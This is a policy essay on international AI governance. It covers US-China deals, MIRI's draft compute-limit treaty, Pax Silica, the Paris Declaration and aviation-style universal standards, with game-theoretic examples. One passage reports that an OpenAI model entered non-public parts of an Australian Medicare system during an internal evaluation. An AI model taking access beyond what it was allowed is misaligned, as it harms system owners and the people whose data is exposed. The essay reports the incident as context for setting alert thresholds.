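Both countries would have reason to hold out for better terms in a deal that limited AI training. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead, while a limit that let China catch up first would give that lead away. Each government may also expect better terms later, which would leave it little reason to settle now. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions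 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage.

The parties could get around this with a short-term agreement that they can renegotiate, because less then depends on the first terms. But a short-term agreement also gives each side less to lose by cheating near the end, and the parties may fail to replace it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 and left both arsenals without a cap (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

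### A draft agreement led by two states

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of Yudkowsky and Soares, published a draft agreement on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards such systems until developers can build them safely. They think this could take decades.

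An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing the rules, so that the coalition can respond quickly. While the council has only two members, neither can outvote the other, so it would not be a supranational authority over either.

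The main limit is on the number of operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is the same as MAGIC's, and developers have already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The thresholds are set cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. The council could change them.

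To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves.

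Because developers keep learning to do more with less compute, the coalition would also ban some machine-learning research, including work that could help developers evade monitoring. This ban looks much harder to check, because a large data centre needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a researcher needs neither until they test an idea at scale. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

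They do not think a deal between only the two countries would work for long. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore try to bring in as many states as possible by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project.

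In this plan, a deal between the United States and China is enough to start a global regime but cannot replace one. The two leading countries would have to follow only rules they had accepted, but the coalition, like Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, would also act against countries that had not joined. Scher and colleagues expect most states to sign willingly once they understand the danger. That may be right for countries with no frontier developers, which would give up little, but it is less certain for countries that hope to have such developers.

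Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, could leak sensitive information through inspections and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. Losing the lead is a particular obstacle because the agreement cannot work without the United States, which would want something in return. The draft could then fail in the kind of bargaining that Fearon describes.

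Calls to slow down have since come from within the American industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If Scher and colleagues are right that the American lead over China is about six months, one such wait would use up between a third and a half of it unless Chinese developers waited too.

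### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks began before any of these proposals. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. The meeting produced no joint statement and did not commit either government to anything, including a second meeting.

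Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024 by affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. But it is a political statement with no legal force, and it does not define human control or give either side a way to check the other's command systems. It also required little sacrifice. Each government probably wanted people to make that decision whatever the other did, which is close to what Oye called harmony.

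The two countries' leaders next made progress on AI in May 2026, when Donald Trump, back in office, met Xi in Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists sales of aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. But on 19 May, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The agreement did not include a date or an agenda.

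On 20 September the two countries' trade negotiators, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later and agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the outcome for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The two versions match closely, except in what they call the technology. The governments' other statements from 2026 overlap less.

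| Occasion in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September: the dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Washington, September: the channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
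| Before Shenzhen, November: the agenda | Incident alerts, testing before release and human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control |

The two governments probably mean the same thing despite the difference in name, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", which he says makes the technology sound fake. The difference could still matter if the two sides ever dispute what the channel covers, since "super intelligence" read literally might exclude every system that exists today.

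The requirements of the September agreement are less clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

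An incident from June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's records had been exposed. If an American model did the same to a Chinese system, Beijing might take it for an attack, and nothing published so far specifies whether Washington would have to send a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this kind of misreading could happen because the countries have no shared criteria for giving notice.

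The September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported. Xi told him the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

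### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's foreign ministry said both leaders called for cooperation but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Trump later said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. These positions are compatible if Trump accepts bilateral guardrails and rejects global ones, which is roughly the approach this section examines.

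The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. Reuters quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a person involved. The first rule would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second would allow it to do so once a commander had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of the Lima statement, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but does not necessarily control it.

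The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima statement, but its wording is less settled. The Lima commitment appeared in both governments' accounts, whereas Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Xi made a general call to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, it would be hard to show that either country had broken it.

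Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence. So the governments are cooperating on incidents and military decisions while competing over the compute that an agreement on training would have to limit.

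Russia joined them for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on the same day. The resulting declaration covered United Nations reform, refined fuel supplies, the jurisdiction of international courts and nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Xi, Putin and Trump Hold First Trilateral Summit, Issue Peace Declaration* (2026). AI was not one of its four points. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, Reuters reported.

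The American and Chinese governments have thus agreed on several statements about AI without first agreeing on political values. But none of the commitments limits what either country may build, so they offer little evidence about the harder kinds of rule. In the repeated game's terms, neither government has yet had to give up a large *T* for future *R*s. The incident channel would help with accidents, but it would do little to help either state discover cheating sooner, because it relies on each government to report on itself.

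Small steps may still be useful. Each exchange lets a government test how candid the other is when little is at stake, and regular meetings give both sides more to lose by walking away. But the process is fragile while it depends on summits and on what individual officials say afterwards. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. A shared list of incidents that require a warning would be a small addition to what they have agreed, but it would give each government a specific commitment to hold the other to.

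## The case for small groups of states

Washington and Beijing can agree on such a list only if both want it. Some writers would rather start with states that already want a rule, if there are enough of them to make a difference, and then give the others a reason to join. The group could include one superpower or neither, so it would not have to wait for the least willing government.

### The fewest states that matter

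In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to get something every member wants, because each member benefits whether or not they contribute. Small groups do better, since each member's share of the benefit is larger and the others notice if one stops contributing. Large groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors.

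Miles Kahler applied this reasoning to diplomacy in "Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers" (1992). He observed that postwar institutions with many members, such as the one that governed trade, often relied on bargaining among a few large powers. But he thought that well-designed institutions could help large numbers of states cooperate. Moisés Naím argued in "Minilateralism" (2009), an article in *Foreign Policy*, that governments should gather the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he put this "magic number" at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced roughly three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions.

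For AI training, the number of states that need to agree may be only two. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, according to the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. All other countries together have about 10 per cent.

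Advanced chips depend on companies in a few places. American companies design most of them, factories in Taiwan make them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A group that included these suppliers could influence countries outside it by deciding who gets the chips. Most proposals for AI clubs rely on this power.

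### Why few states volunteer

Like AI treaties, environmental treaties have no third party to enforce them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study what such treaties can achieve. In both, when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty can do little to improve on what they would do without one.

An example with ten equal states shows why. Each state decides whether to exercise restraint, say by limiting how its companies train AI models. A state that does so loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would act alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. If all ten acted, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5 each and 65 in total.

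Suppose that some of the states form a group whose members restrain themselves whenever this leaves them better off. If a group of *k* members does so, each member gets *k* − 3.5 points and each outsider gets *k*. The group needs at least four members for restraint to be worthwhile, because each member would lose half a point in a group of three but gain half a point in a group of four.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten states |
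|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (the group does not act) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | 65 |

The group of four holds together because, if one member left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing. If a member left a larger group, the others would carry on, so it would save 3.5 and lose only 1. Larger groups therefore shrink to four, the only size at which a group both acts and lasts. The group of four achieves 26 of the possible 65, and the six outsiders receive 24 of that, so every state would like the group to exist but would rather be outside it.

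The number of volunteers is also a poor guide to what they achieve. If each state gave up 8.5 by showing restraint, instead of 3.5, the stable group would have nine members but produce a total gain of only 13.5 out of a possible 15. If each gave up only 1.5, the group would have two members and produce 17 out of a possible 85. In this example, fewer states join when there is more to gain from cooperating.

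### Making membership worth having

A penalty on outsiders changes the result. With the original cost of 3.5, a state that leaves a group of five or more gains 2.5. If the others can impose a penalty of *p* on it, a member of a group of *k* will stay as long as

*k* − 3.5 ≥ (*k* − 1) − *p*, or *p* ≥ 2.5.

A penalty of 2.5 or more therefore makes full membership stable. The *k* cancels out, so the same penalty works for any group larger than four. A benefit worth 2.5 that only members receive would have the same effect.

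In practice the penalty will probably grow with the number of states that impose it. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.6. Four members can impose only 2.4, so the group stays at four. Five could impose 3, which would make every other state want to join. A payment of slightly more than 0.1 would bring in the fifth state, and the group would then grow without further payments.

The economist William Nordhaus tested this idea in a model of the world economy in "Climate Clubs" (2015). Members would set a carbon dioxide price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club that made large cuts in emissions was stable. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in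 all or nearly all regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, because for many the cuts cost more than the tariff did.

Outsiders have more reason to believe the threat of Nordhaus's penalty, a small tariff, than the threat of a ban on chip sales. A small tariff tends to benefit the country that imposes it by lowering the price it pays for imports. A chip ban costs the country's own companies money, and they will press for exceptions. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but China could hold back rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need.

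Real states also differ from one another far more than the ten in the example do. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting a limit on training, and it may badly want chips. The United States would give up its lead, and no other country can quickly deny it chips that its own companies design. The states easiest to recruit into a chip club are therefore likely to be those whose restraint matters least.

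### Safety rules in return for chips and markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, made the earliest detailed proposal of this kind for AI, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. It would certify countries and leave national regulators to police companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

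Member states would penalise uncertified countries by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included those countries' AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips needed to build AI. This would give governments a strong reason to seek certification, but the ban might be hard to apply. As AI spreads through factories and offices, almost any product could have involved it at some stage. Customs officers would then have to trace each product's history or block nearly all trade. The scheme also leaves out military AI, where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

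*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would apply the penalty only to chips, which are easier to count. An international agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The paper also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

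*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gave the exchange its best-known name. O'Keefe wanted the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI to make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to prevent outsiders from undercutting the rules. He modelled the proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. That programme also shows that countries can divert technology to military use after receiving it. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

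The outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided countries into three tiers of access to chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, a large middle group would have faced some controls, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would have remained cut off. The rule governed where chips and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) could go, but it did not require countries to regulate how their developers trained models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

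A government that passed a safety law in return for chips would want to know that the offer would still stand after the next American election. A treaty could give that government more assurance than an export rule, but both the president and the Senate would have to support the treaty.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Other proposals would start without either superpower, among middle powers, which have considerable wealth or technology but cannot match the United States or China alone. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues suggest that these states first accept limits and then put economic pressure on countries that stay out. The pressure would increase as more states joined, until even a superpower preferred to join. This is the tipping point from the ten-state example. However, a superpower that expected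 to win the race might tolerate a great deal of pressure.

Middle powers have some leverage, since ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips are hard to replace. But the Netherlands and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. A boycott would also work slowly against a country that already had large data centres full of chips.

In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a looser version of this idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he urged middle powers to act together. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

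The leaders of nine countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in Paris on 9 November 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom (Government.nl, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, but the heads of nine companies did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the declaration covers some frontier training in the United States.

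The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. All the signatories would work towards common methods of evaluation and publish findings that were not sensitive. Governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but left open how these would work and whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

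None of these safety commitments comes with a deadline or a penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. A company that broke its word would probably suffer only embarrassment. Google, Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, were not on the Dutch government's list. Voluntary codes can also fade. The G7 governments updated the reporting framework of their Hiroshima AI Process in May 2026, but their leaders' statements the following month did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues note.

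### Pax Silica

The largest AI club is Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI depends on. It began in Washington on 12 December 2025 with a declaration by the United States, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Israel as a seventh signatory that day, but BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* reports that Israel attended but did not sign.

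Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India were among the countries that joined in the following months. Ten more members joined at a summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union. That brought the total to 24, up from the six founders BowerGroupAsia counted.

Joining the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is not legally binding, required little of its members. They say they wish to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to unfair trade practices and cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They call trustworthy AI systems essential, but the declaration sets no standard for them and does not contain the word "safety".

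At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It supports "pro-innovation regulation" and joint research and investment, but places no safety duties on developers. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Members that later wanted to limit training would have to explain how that fitted this approach.

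The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 went somewhat further. Its signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying what to protect. It covers sensitive technologies, such as components and manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks. They also proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of national protections.

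But the declaration creates no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It also includes no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export controls, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports. Each government still decides what to sell to China.

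| Text | States that signed | What they agreed | Safety rules for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 24 by June 2026 | Closer economic cooperation and protection of sensitive technology | None |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | "Pro-innovation regulation", joint research and investment | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Shared definitions of what to protect, and plans for five working groups | None, though one group would cover security and resilience |
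| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9, with 9 companies | Evaluation, disclosure, and ways to shut models down | Several, with no penalties |

Pax Silica is therefore a club for supply-chain security. Its rapid growth is weak evidence that states would join a safety club, because members have not had to give up anything as valuable as progress in AI. This is like a version of the ten-state example in which states lose almost nothing by restraining themselves, so a large membership would not show whether they would still join if they had more to lose.

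Pax Silica could still provide some of the tools a safety club would need. Helberg has described a "Pax Pass" that would speed partners' shipments of AI goods through Panama, a benefit outsiders would not receive. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a system to verify the location and authorised use of advanced American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). This system would give the coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues some of the information it would need to enforce a limit on training.

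These plans are at an early stage. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### Rival blocs and latecomers

China treats Pax Silica as a bloc aimed at it. The day after the San Francisco signing, a foreign ministry spokesperson said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed "small circles", 凤凰网 reported. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain. China has also been building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

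A rival bloc weakens a club's penalty. Suppose the penalty in the ten-state example is 3, enough to keep all ten states in. If another group offers departing states a substitute worth 1, the penalty falls to 2 and members start to leave. Chinese chips could become such a substitute as they improve. Refusing to sell chips to China may speed up that improvement by giving Chinese companies a protected market at home, so the club's leverage may be greatest in its first years.

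Rival groups of states do less damage in some fields than in others. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a climate model in which talks among the 20 or so largest emitters help even if they split into two or three rival treaties. Each ton of carbon dioxide that one bloc cuts benefits everyone and does not help the other bloc overtake it. The same may be true of common testing methods for AI, since two blocs that each test their models are better than none. But if only one bloc limits AI training, the other may take the lead.

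Exclusion also affects countries inside the group or on its edge. France has not joined Pax Silica separately from the EU. It called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. The European Commission, by contrast, argues in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that such cooperation will contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

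The Philippines is a member, but *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people there have protested against the alliance over a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Their government's membership had given them little say over the hub.

Supporters of clubs reply that a small group can admit more members later. Naím suggested that the largest economies could make a trade deal among themselves and let any other country join. Trade rules spread in roughly this way, from 23 founding parties in 1947 to the more than 160 members of today's World Trade Organization. Even the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began with seven states, eventually admitted China. The Paris declaration is open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).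 Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Both the United States and China belong to the G20.

Admitting new members can be slow, however. China spent 15 years negotiating its entry into the world trade system, which is a very long time in AI. It also had to accept many rules that others had already written, as would countries that joined an AI group late.

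Much depends on the requirements for membership. Under jurisdictional certification, any country whose regulator met the standard could qualify, including a one-party state. O'Keefe's group would start with democracies, and Pax Silica's members describe themselves as "aligned partners". Even if China adopted every safety rule in the Paris declaration, it would still not be an aligned partner of the United States, so the prospect of membership would give it little reason to adopt them.

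## The case for including every state as an equal

Many governments and UN officials want all states to help make the rules for AI, on equal terms and with the right to refuse a rule. They see no need for an authority above states. They object that under a deal between the United States and China, or a club of aligned countries, everyone else would have to live with rules they had no part in writing. A body open to every country would also not have to decide whether China was an aligned partner, because China would already be a member.

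António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same conference, Xi Jinping presented China's new AI organisation as a response to the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Guterres has at times wanted more than a forum for discussion. In 2023 he supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But even that agency inspects under agreements each state has signed, and it cannot itself punish violators.

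### What the other countries would gain

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a UN advisory body, counted which countries had taken part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The second figure matters more, because only the G7 countries could have joined all seven initiatives, one of which was a G7 statement. People in those 118 countries use AI models trained by companies elsewhere, and their governments will have less reason to enforce rules that they first saw when the text was finished.

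Most of these governments have no frontier developers to restrain, and they mainly want access to AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined governments' statements at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, and found that universal access to the technology was the recurring theme that could produce commitments. The statements contained very little on how to stop AI development from threatening peace or security. A universal body might therefore spend much more time spreading AI than limiting it.

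It could still be useful for safety, because access could be part of a bargain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal has the same structure. But the UN owns no advanced chips, so it could promise only what American and Chinese companies, and the governments that license their exports, were willing to supply.

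Common standards would benefit rich and poor countries alike. If each of the UN's 193 members had its own tests for AI models and accepted another country's results only under a bilateral agreement, covering every pair of countries would take 18,528 agreements (193 × 192 ÷ 2). One common standard would replace them all. If only half the countries adopted it, it would cover about a quarter of the pairs, so each new member adds more pairs than the one before. This calculation overstates the benefit of universal membership, because it counts two small islands that trade almost nothing as equal to the United States and the European Union. Still, small countries probably have the most to gain, because a developer that will run a special test to enter the American market may not do so for a country of two million people.

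China's support is less simple. According to the Carnegie Endowment, its premier, Li Qiang, presented a 13-point plan for global AI governance in July 2025 that emphasised multilateral collaboration, including on safety. A year later Beijing submitted a paper to the UN on "digital sovereignty", under which all countries have the right to choose their own path in developing the technology. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* describes this as the doctrine behind the new organisation. The doctrine appeals to governments that dislike conditions on what they buy, but it is hard to reconcile with any common limit on training because it would let each country choose to race.

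### How civil aviation does it

The International Civil Aviation Organization has 193 member states and no power to compel them. It still produces detailed rules that most of the world follows, under a procedure set out in the 1944 Chicago Convention.

Specialists draft a standard, and the organisation's Council, which the member states elect, adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of members object within a set period of at least three months. Under Article 38, a state can still depart from the standard without anyone's permission, provided that it notifies the organisation immediately. If the Council has amended an existing standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. The Council then informs every other member of the departure.

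International rules usually bind a government only after it acts to join a treaty, which can take years. An aviation standard, by contrast, applies unless a government acts to depart from it, so an inattentive or divided government is still subject to it.

Other states penalise departures from agreed standards. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration judged that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. The restriction lasted until September 2023. The United States acted alone, but it applied standards that Mexico had accepted, which made the decision easier to defend and gave Mexico a clear way to get it reversed.

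The system has one small supranational element. Under Article 12 of the convention, the organisation's rules of the air apply without exception over the high seas, so a state cannot opt out by notifying a difference. The organisation can bind states there because no government has sovereignty over that airspace.

The system also did not need every great power at the start. The Soviet Union joined only in 1970, and its absence did member countries limited harm because its airliners had to obey local rules whenever they flew to those countries.

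A similar procedure could work for testing AI models or reporting incidents. A public list of departures would show regulators and customers whose test results to trust. But airliners have to land in other countries, while a developer can train a model, and a military can use one, entirely within its own borders. Governments also want their own airliners to be safe, whatever other governments do. Article 38 suits rules where a state that departs mainly hurts itself. It would be less suited to a limit on training, because a notice of departure from the United States or China would remove most of the restraint that the limit was meant to achieve.

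### Whose standard wins

States compete even over rules of that kind. In the Battle of the Sexes, the coordination problem in which the two states prefer different standards, the payoffs might look like this.

| | B uses standard X | B uses standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses standard X | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses standard Y | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

If A adopts X first and cannot easily change, B gets 2 by following and 1 by holding out, so B follows. The agreement will then need no outside enforcement, but A gets the larger share because it moved first.

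Stephen Krasner's "Global Communications and National Power" (1991) argued that in most international disputes over communications, states could usually see that a common arrangement would help them all, but they fought over which one to have. Krasner thought power settled the matter, because a strong state could influence who took part, move first, or change the other side's payoffs with threats and rewards.

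His cases also show when weak states can win concessions. On radio broadcasting across borders, and on satellites that photograph other countries, states disagreed about basic principles and the strong ones largely did as they pleased. Weak states gained more when countries negotiated how to share radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Rich countries preferred to allocate these first come, first served, while developing countries feared that nothing would be left by the time they could launch a satellite. But each developing country had a vote in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the radio spectrum, and any country that ignored an agreed plan could interfere with others' signals. In 1988 the ITU's members agreed on a plan that reserved at least one orbital position for every country in certain frequency bands.

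Developing countries have less of that leverage over AI. A government with no large data centres has a vote in the UN, but it has nothing like a radio transmitter that it could use to disrupt an American training run. It can bargain with its market, its minerals or its willingness to host data centres, but most countries have only a little of each.

A universal body can also fail to coordinate at all. In 1966, at a meeting in Oslo, the ITU's members could not agree on one system for colour television in Europe. France and the Soviet Union used one system while West Germany and Britain used another, and the division lasted for decades. People could still watch television, so the failure was tolerable. Two rival methods for testing AI models would probably be tolerable too, though developers would have to run both.

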